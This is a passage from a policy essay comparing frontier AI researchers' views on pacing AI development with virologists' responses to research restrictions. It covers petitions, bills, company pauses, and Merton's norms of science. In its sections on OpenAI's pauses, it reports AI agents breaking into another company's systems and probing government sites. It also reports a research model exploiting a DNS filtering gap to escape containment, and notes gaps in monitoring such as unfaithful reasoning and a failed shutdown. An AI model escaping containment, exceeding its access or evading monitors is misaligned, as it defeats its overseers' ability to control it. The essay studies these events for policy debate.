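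For judging what AI researchers think, even perfect headcounts would be the wrong ones to use. The signatories include recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and a lawyer, and the headcounts include many more people in such jobs. Nobody has worked out what share of the research staff signed. Mowshowitz thinks it was much higher among the most prominent people, and the names at the top of the list support this:

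- **Anthropic:** Amodei, several co-founders and the head of pretraining, whose team trains the base models behind Claude
- **OpenAI:** the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen
- **Meta:** the chief scientist of its AI division, Shengjia Zhao
- **Google DeepMind:** the chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and a vice president for AI safety, Anca Dragan

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, but neither is among the first 20 names on its website.

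*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the first day that Anthropic and OpenAI had also officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded. It said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government.

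These endorsements make the signatures harder to interpret. An employee who signs a text that the chief executive has also signed takes little risk, and may feel pressure to sign. Yet hundreds of people signed anonymously, including roughly a third of Google's signatories but less than a quarter of those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff may have felt safer giving their names where their employer had publicly agreed with them, though none of the anonymous signatories has explained the choice.

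The list had grown to 1,224 names by the next day, when Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such agreement was striking among companies that are often bitter rivals. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which alarmed many people in the industry and probably increased the number of signatures.

### Is it too weak?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, went through the statement clause by clause. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. The statement opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is closer to 2% or to more than 90%. If engineers disagreed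 that much about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

He thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, since outsiders would think of recent hacking incidents while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He also thought the references to security measures and oversight would make readers believe ordinary methods could solve the problem. He proposed saying instead that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control".

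Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought that many fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". That seems right, since at least one OpenAI employee who signed, Vie McCoy, wrote that she was not in favour of stopping and would fight to make sure that any pause ended. Mowshowitz also didn't consider the security measures a distraction, since people can agree that they are necessary before arguing about whether they are enough.

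The reply explains the statement's wording but does not fully answer Soares. A government official who reads the statement learns that more than a thousand insiders want a contingency plan, but not that some of them think their own industry might kill everyone. That fact might be more persuasive than another few hundred names.

### Does it serve the companies?

Some people suspect AI companies of asking for a slowdown out of self-interest. An agreed limit on the pace of development could keep rivals from overtaking the leading company, and talk of a product's dangerous powers can also advertise it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump and his allies dismissed industry leaders' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

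Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, made a more careful version of this argument about Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf concluded that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties.

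The July signatories avoided part of this objection by asking a government for help. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in his comment that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by individual companies. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, signed despite being "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

But nothing in the request would prevent capture by the companies. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government was involved, and OpenAI offered to help design them. The companies have most of the necessary technical knowledge, so they will probably have a large role whatever happens. The political theorist Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity should set the pace, rather than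 companies or governments. Companies would find such an assembly much harder to capture, though it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

### Does it invite overreach?

Other critics fear that a system able to slow AI everywhere could give too much power to whoever controls it. Mowshowitz didn't take very seriously the people who he said warn of "international tyranny" at any mention of preparing for cooperation, but several signatories had similar worries. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI thought rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, where few people could examine them. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

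Drago replied that any mechanism people invent in a crisis is sure to be a bad one, so anyone worried about abuse should want to start early. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, agreed that a poorly designed system could do more harm than good. She wanted any system to depend on rigorous measurements of risk, and stressed that building the capacity is not the same as deciding to use it.

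The history of virology partly supports them. In 2014 the US government stopped a class of experiments and only then negotiated with researchers about which projects it had meant. Preparation might have avoided some of that, but it doesn't guarantee clear rules. Officials had more than a year to write the 2026 policy and still left its key terms unclear. Song's distinction also doesn't address the risk that once governments can slow AI development, they will find it much easier to do so, including for reasons the signatories would reject.

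### What has the US government done?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article predicted that the statement would fail because the US government did not want to give international bodies control over important technology. So far this prediction has held up well.

In mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development. Trump responded two days later that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He had dinner with Amodei two weeks later but did not change his mind. Trump argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, 2026).

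On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

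The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents after a state visit by President Xi Jinping in September. This is the closest the government has come to the international effort that signatories wanted. Reporting accidents to each other may make it easier for the two countries to trust each other later, but the hotline does not let either country check how fast the other is developing AI. Within days of the announcement, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down further cooperation.

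### What have the signatories done?

In his September essay, Amodei went much further than the July statement, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. His reasons were that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer, and that OpenAI's break-in had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

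His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify what the companies were doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. This step is the easiest for a company to take alone because evaluators do not by themselves slow it down.

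In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. The July signatories had not specified who would impose limits or which companies they would cover. Under this law, a government would impose them on every frontier company in the country. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

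In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. He was less impressed by Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example for others. He wrote that even the company's best practices were "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied them would not be safe either.

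Amodei is only one signatory, and an unusually powerful one. Nobody has asked the other signatories whether they also went from wanting the option to slow down to wanting to slow down between July and November.

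## What happens when a restriction on AI work is binding or immediate?

Virologists got their reputation for resisting restraint by objecting to rules that stopped their work immediately. AI researchers have rarely faced such a rule. The nearest cases are a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a government order that made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days in June 2026, and two pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself later that year. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies backed the California bill, although most of the big companies opposed it. The companies have stopped some work after accidents, but they decided on their own when to resume.

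### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to put legal safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. No released model had clearly reached that size.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators. So the bill was binding, but it would have stopped work only where a developer could not control a serious danger,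 and the developer would have been the first to judge whether it could.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter in August 2024 that called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Andrew Ng also opposed it because he wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and so did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who wrote in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities and small companies.

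Hardly any university could afford a $100 million training run, so the bill would not have directly regulated the work Li was defending. She feared that companies would stop sharing the models academics depend on if the law required companies to be able to shut those models down. The final text addressed part of this concern by limiting the requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Like the founders of Scientists for Science in 2014, some of the strongest opponents worked just outside a rule's scope and doubted that it would stay narrow.

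OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that it would slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. For example, legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm happened. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

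In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. This is the best evidence that some AI researchers will support a binding rule on their own work. They backed a specific bill that was ready to become law, many of them against their employer's position. But they were a small share of the companies' staff, some had already left, and nobody surveyed the rest. The bill was also much easier to accept than the 2014 funding pause, because their projects could have continued the day after it was signed.

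Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. Partly because of the controversy, state legislators then put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Their next bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would make large developers publish their own plans for assessing and reducing risk, a binding requirement that doesn't stop anything by itself.

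### The models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the system that has developed since as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

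This was the closest AI has come to the kind of restriction virologists faced in 2014 and 2025. A government imposed it immediately on one company, while that company's competitors could keep selling. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied, but we can infer little from that about what they thought, since Anthropic would have broken the law by refusing and OpenAI had just seen what the government could do.

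The staff's later behaviour is a little more informative. Less than four weeks after the models returned, 533 Anthropic employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the same government to support tools for slowing AI down. The sudden, one-sided restriction had evidently not turned them against all government involvement. Many virologists, by contrast, became warier of new rules after the 2014 pause. But the June order took finished models away from customers for less than three weeks, while some virologists could not do their experiments for three years.

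### A request for an agreed pace

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, including Wiener, asked frontier AI companies to act without waiting for a government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted every frontier company to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate among themselves and third parties would verify. They thought that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

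The request came close to meeting Anthropic's stated condition for slowing down, which is that its rivals verifiably do the same. It let the companies decide what would trigger and end a slowdown, terms that influenza researchers had liked in 2012.

Six days later, OpenAI set out its policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which did not mention the legislators' request but took a similar position. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that the world needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop. At a staff meeting that week, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), which noted that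 agreement might be difficult. Amodei's September essay also called for agreed limits on speed.

The heads of two leading companies wanted roughly what the legislators had asked for. One obstacle was antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. The five legislators' statement doesn't protect the companies from it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe buildings.

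Influenza researchers did not have this problem in 2012. Their laboratories competed for discoveries rather than customers, so the organisers could ask their rivals to stop. The legislators were asking AI companies to do something that may be illegal unless Congress acts. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that declines is unwilling or is avoiding legal risk.

### The bills in Congress

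By early December 2026 there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would bind the companies:

- **FRONTIER Act:** The revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
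- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government standards. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs go into developing them.

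The last of these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the first proposal in Congress that would authorize someone to do what the July signatories wanted the world to be able to do.

The SAFE and MONITOR bills appeared only in the week before Hashim and colleagues wrote, so the companies' positions on them have to be inferred mostly from earlier statements about regulation in general. Lehane had written in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules and expected to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar". He wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded companies at the frontier. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, had a similar scope, and Newsom had vetoed it partly because that scope was so narrow. Anthropic's position is closer to the strictest bill, because the law Amodei outlined in November also included embedded evaluators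 and speed limits.

OpenAI's view of state laws has changed more clearly. In 2024 it wanted California to leave AI regulation to Congress. In September 2026 Lehane urged states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts, endorsed four more California bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. But the four bills concern auditors, independent assessors, children's use of chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of them would stop OpenAI from training a model, so endorsing them is weak evidence that it would accept a law that could stop it.

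Safety groups wanted more than a general commitment. Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for at least three things: binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). Most of the organisations were advocacy and consumer groups, though FAR.AI also does technical research on AI safety. The revised FRONTIER Act does not fully meet the first demand. Some supporters of its earlier version preferred a lighter approach. One of them, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, told Capitol Releases that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules.

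Researchers who favour an international slowdown might still object to the SAFE AI Act because a US law can limit Anthropic and OpenAI but not a company in China. The 2014 funding pause had the same gap. The timing could also cause trouble, because the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Officials could therefore stop work long before companies knew the detailed standards, which is what virologists complained about most.

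### OpenAI's pause in August

The companies' conduct is better documented than their views on these bills. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

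On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". By 10 August the company had halted some internal work on a new model, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a longer pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat or break rules to get the reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with much of the other work on Astra, and allowed safety research to restart first.

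The announcement gives the reasons for the pause but doesn't name the people who ordered it. OpenAI ended the two-week pause itself, after strengthening the barriers around its research systems and monitoring more of its training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched. Automated systems check a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. If they detect a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. One weakness, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's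 chief scientist, said the company was aware of this and had designed its training to make such deception less likely.

OpenAI's pause was self-restraint, since no law required it and OpenAI described the costs and delays as great. The company paused much as a virology laboratory might close after a leak, to repair the building and then continue the same experiments, and not because it thought nobody should build such models. It launched Astra less than four weeks after the announcement.

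### The escape of 20 September

The repairs soon failed. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An escape onto the internet would presumably count as the most serious kind of alert. If so, the model ran about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

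OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. The pause covered training and evaluating the company's most capable models and any use of them with tools, though customers could still use ChatGPT. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from the day of the escape, which would make it 11 days long. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

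This time OpenAI also abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the model's training had already penalised this kind of escape, so fixing the filter alone would have left part of the problem unsolved.

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case that autumn of researchers' own judgement delaying a product, though the company made the decision. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety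 cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and described a new campaign to search the company's research systems for ways a model could escape. In November OpenAI said that it could now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that its monitoring would halt work automatically if a model reached the internet (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A 35-second stop would have made little difference in September unless the automatic shutdown had worked, because the long delay came before anyone gave an order.

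OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Every large computer system has flaws, so these findings do not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, but they show why the Cambridge Working Group had wanted somebody other than the researchers to judge when dangerous work could continue.

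| | Influenza researchers, 2012 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the pause? | Leading researchers from several countries | The company | The company |
| Whose work stopped? | Most of the main competing laboratories' | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| When did the public hear of it? | On the first day | Apparently after the two weeks | On 25 September |
| Who ended it? | The signatories | The company | The company |
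| How long did it last? | Just over a year | Two weeks, longer for some work | 11 days |

The influenza pause lasted far longer than OpenAI's, partly because its organisers had persuaded their rivals to join. OpenAI stopped mostly alone, although Anthropic held back some work after its models escaped from tests run by outside companies. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

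Both companies also acted under political pressure, as the influenza researchers had. Senators were investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and members of Congress were working on a bill for an AI "kill switch". The pauses therefore can't show what the companies would have done without that pressure.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds at which the company must take more care. One applies to AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

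Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also thought the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

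Meeting the threshold did not lead to a pause. The first version of the policy, from 2023, promised that Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that unilateral promise in its February 2026 rewrite, and has since relied more on regular public reports about its models' risks and how it controls them. When Anthropic meets the threshold now, it mainly has to justify what it is doing. In October it had already given METR staff the employee-like access that Amodei had promised.

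Anthropic applied to itself the kind of forecast-based rule that many virologists dislike, and concluded that it had crossed the threshold. Admitting this was probably easier because crossing the threshold did not stop any of its work. A virologist who admits that an experiment crosses the threshold in the 2026 ban cannot get federal money for it.

### Releases that autumn

None of this visibly slowed the release of new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it disclosed that it had met its threshold and two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months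 after it held back GPT-6.1.

Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint because a company may train a model well before releasing it, so a pause in September might affect only later models. Without the delays, OpenAI could have done its largest reinforcement learning run much sooner. Still, the pauses were short enough for OpenAI to stay near the front of the field. They show that a company will stop for a few weeks to fix a danger it has just seen, but they don't show whether it would stop for a year while its competitors kept going.

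## How does professional identity shape these views?

Scientists can take a restriction on their research as an accusation. A virologist who chose the field to help prevent epidemics may take the phrase "dangerous gain-of-function research" to mean that officials see virologists as a danger to the public. She may also resent that people outside virology wrote the rule. If such reactions matter, scientists judge a restriction partly by what it implies about them and about who may govern their field, so they might accept a strict rule from colleagues but reject a mild one from a politician.

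### The norms of science

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists learn from one another and come to feel as matters of conscience:

- **Universalism:** Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it.
- **Communism:** Discoveries belong to everyone, so a scientist has a duty to publish them.
- **Disinterestedness:** The profession keeps self-interest in check, mainly because experts examine each other's work.
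- **Organized skepticism:** Scientists should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even on subjects that other institutions treat as settled.

Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought they rarely commit fraud because expert colleagues would catch them. Someone who believes this will naturally want those colleagues to judge risky experiments too. Merton expected conflict "whenever other institutions extend their control over science", and his main example was the totalitarian governments of the time.

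These norms fit some of what virologists did after 2011. Merton described secrecy as the antithesis of the norm he called communism, and noted that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when nobody has a selfish motive for it. The NSABB had no selfish motive when it asked two influenza teams to leave out details, but its request still went against a strong norm. A post on Vincent Racaniello's virology blog defended judgement by peers. It recommended the usual process of applying for a grant, having other scientists review the proposal, and publishing the results in a journal. It also questioned why influenza researchers had risked a public outcry by announcing some planned experiments.

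The norms fit frontier AI companies less well. Merton thought the norm of communism was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and these companies keep many of their methods secret. Much of their research never goes through outside peer review. Their staff may find it easier to accept outside evaluators or a government regulator because neither would replace a system of self-government that they value.

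### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied boundary work, in which scientists arguing with outsiders emphasise selected features of science to set it apart from other activities. He found that scientists did this to win authority from other professions, exclude rivals as pseudo-scientists, and protect their autonomy.

His example of protecting autonomy came from a dispute over national security. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an engineering meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued against controls on university research by separating basic from applied research. It said that universities produce basic knowledge, which had contributed very little to Soviet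 military strength, so the government should leave their research alone. But the panel blurred this distinction when it discussed benefits, arguing that university research was essential to American technology and hinting that it needed more money.

Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, because science really is both basic and applied. Virologists' uses of "gain of function" deserve the same caution. The 2023 commentary used the term very broadly when it listed benefits, and Stanley Perlman used it very narrowly when he discussed danger. Both uses are defensible, and they came from different people. But a reader who combined them would think the research was indispensable and had no dangerous form.

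Andrew Ng made a distinction much like the panel's when he opposed California's SB 1047 and proposed regulating only harmful uses of AI. His approach would make users responsible for most of the harm and leave developers free to work. That may be sensible for most AI systems, but it is harder to defend for OpenAI's agents, which broke into another company's systems during research, before any customer could misuse them.

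### Who counts as an expert?

In July 2014, days after the Cambridge Working Group published its statement, Racaniello and his co-hosts discussed it on their podcast, *This Week in Virology*. According to a critic's blog post, *TWIV294* (2014), they said the group was "damaging science irreparably" and dismissed Marc Lipsitch because he was an epidemiologist. Dickson Despommier, a parasitologist, reportedly asked whether the group was right-wing and compared its attitude to the McCarthy era.

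The critic plainly disliked the programme, but another listener's notes, posted as a comment on *Scientists For Science*, support parts of the critic's account. According to the notes, Racaniello was satisfied with the existing controls, feared that the Cambridge group would dominate any conference, and suggested forming Scientists for Science. The hosts seem less hostile in the notes, however, because Despommier favoured a conference like Asilomar and another host agreed.

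Neither listener recorded anyone claiming that scientists should be free to do any experiment they choose. The hosts mostly defended the people and committees who already made the decisions. Some influenza virologists went further at a meeting in Hanover that December and wanted to continue without any additional regulation, according to the same critic's *VolkswagenStiftung conference on Dual use research on microbes*.

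Virologists had good reason to say that their critics lacked relevant expertise. It takes experience to judge what a mutation might do or whether a weakened virus would answer the same research question. Officials without enough of it can stop the wrong projects when they apply a broad definition, as they apparently did in 2025. The founders of Scientists for Science asked for "outside experts with the background and skills" to assess specific experiments in existing laboratories, and didn't insist that only virologists could judge.

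But epidemiologists also had relevant expertise. They study whether one infected person is likely to start an outbreak, and much of the gap between Ron Fouchier's and Lipsitch's estimates came from an assumption about how well quarantine would work. The critic pointed out that Lipsitch had 56 papers in a medical database that mentioned viruses, while the parasitologist on the podcast had one. Paper counts are a crude measure of expertise, but these suggest that the hosts applied their standard unevenly. Dismissing a calculation because of its author's field, without finding an error in it, is also hard to reconcile with Merton's universalism.

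### A technical or a political question?

M. Anthony Mills, who writes on science policy, argued in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis, spring 2025) that virologists lost because they treated a political question as a technical one. He thinks both sides relied too much on expertise.

Virologists spent years debating policy and justified their experiments by the benefits to public health, and Mills doesn't claim that they ignored society. But they mostly debated other experts, in journals and on committees, about how to calculate risks and benefits. At a 2015 workshop Fouchier told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Most Americans had never heard of the research, and nobody had tried very hard to persuade them that it was worth the risk or the money.

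Mills argues that scientists need public permission for research that could endanger everyone, even though the public lacks expertise, which is the usual objection to letting it decide. Experts can inform a decision about how much risk to accept, but that decision also depends on what people value. Volunteers in a drug trial can refuse to take part, but people who might catch an escaped virus can consent or refuse only through politics.

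A virologist may know best how likely an accident is, but that gives her no special authority to decide what chance of a pandemic other people should accept. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI took a similar view of the pace of AI when he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why virologists lost. The Cambridge Working Group also campaigned mainly among experts, and it asked for a quantitative risk assessment. Covid-19 and the suspicion of a leak in Wuhan then made the dispute partisan. The New Atlantis article acknowledges all this, and a public campaign for bird flu experiments in 2014 seems unlikely to have prevented it. Such a campaign might even have led to a ban sooner, if people had disliked what they learned.

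### What life scientists told a survey in 2007

The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) covers a wider group than podcasts and public statements, which come from people who already have strong opinions. In 2007, the council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a random sample of 10,000 of the association's life scientists, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire.

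Of the 1,744 people who answered a question about their own conduct, 260 (15%) said they had acted because of concerns about dual-use research. Some had ended collaborations, decided against a project or kept results to themselves. No rule required these actions, so much of this was self-restraint, and it happened four years before the bird flu dispute. The restraint was not always desirable, since a few respondents commented on foreigners as security risks, which may explain some of the avoided collaborations.

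Respondents strongly preferred professional codes to new government rules:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| The lead scientist should make the first assessment of possible misuse | 87% |
| Professional societies should have a code of conduct | 82% |
| Funders should require applicants to state that they have considered misuse | 60% |
| Access to particular agents or toxins should be more restricted | 47% |
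| Institutions should review all proposals with dual-use potential before submission | 41% |
| Dual-use research needs more federal oversight | 26% |
| Publication should be restricted where findings could be misused | 21% |

The top and bottom of the table are what one would expect from Merton. Scientists wanted to govern themselves, and they were less than half as willing to restrict publication as to restrict access to dangerous agents. They rejected federal oversight, but apparently not because they thought the danger was negligible. On average, they saw a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone carry out a bioterrorist attack within five years.

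The middle of the table fits the identity explanation less well. More respondents would accept a written statement to a funder, often a federal agency, than a full review by their own institution. They may have cared more about how much work a rule would create than about who imposed it. Codes of conduct also require little effort, and two thirds of respondents didn't know whether their societies had one that covered dual-use research.

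The National Research Council warned against generalising from these results because only about 16% of the sample finished the survey and nobody could compare them with the rest. People who worked with dangerous agents may have been more likely to reply. The questions also focused on deliberate misuse, while the later dispute was largely about accidents.

### Concern as part of the job

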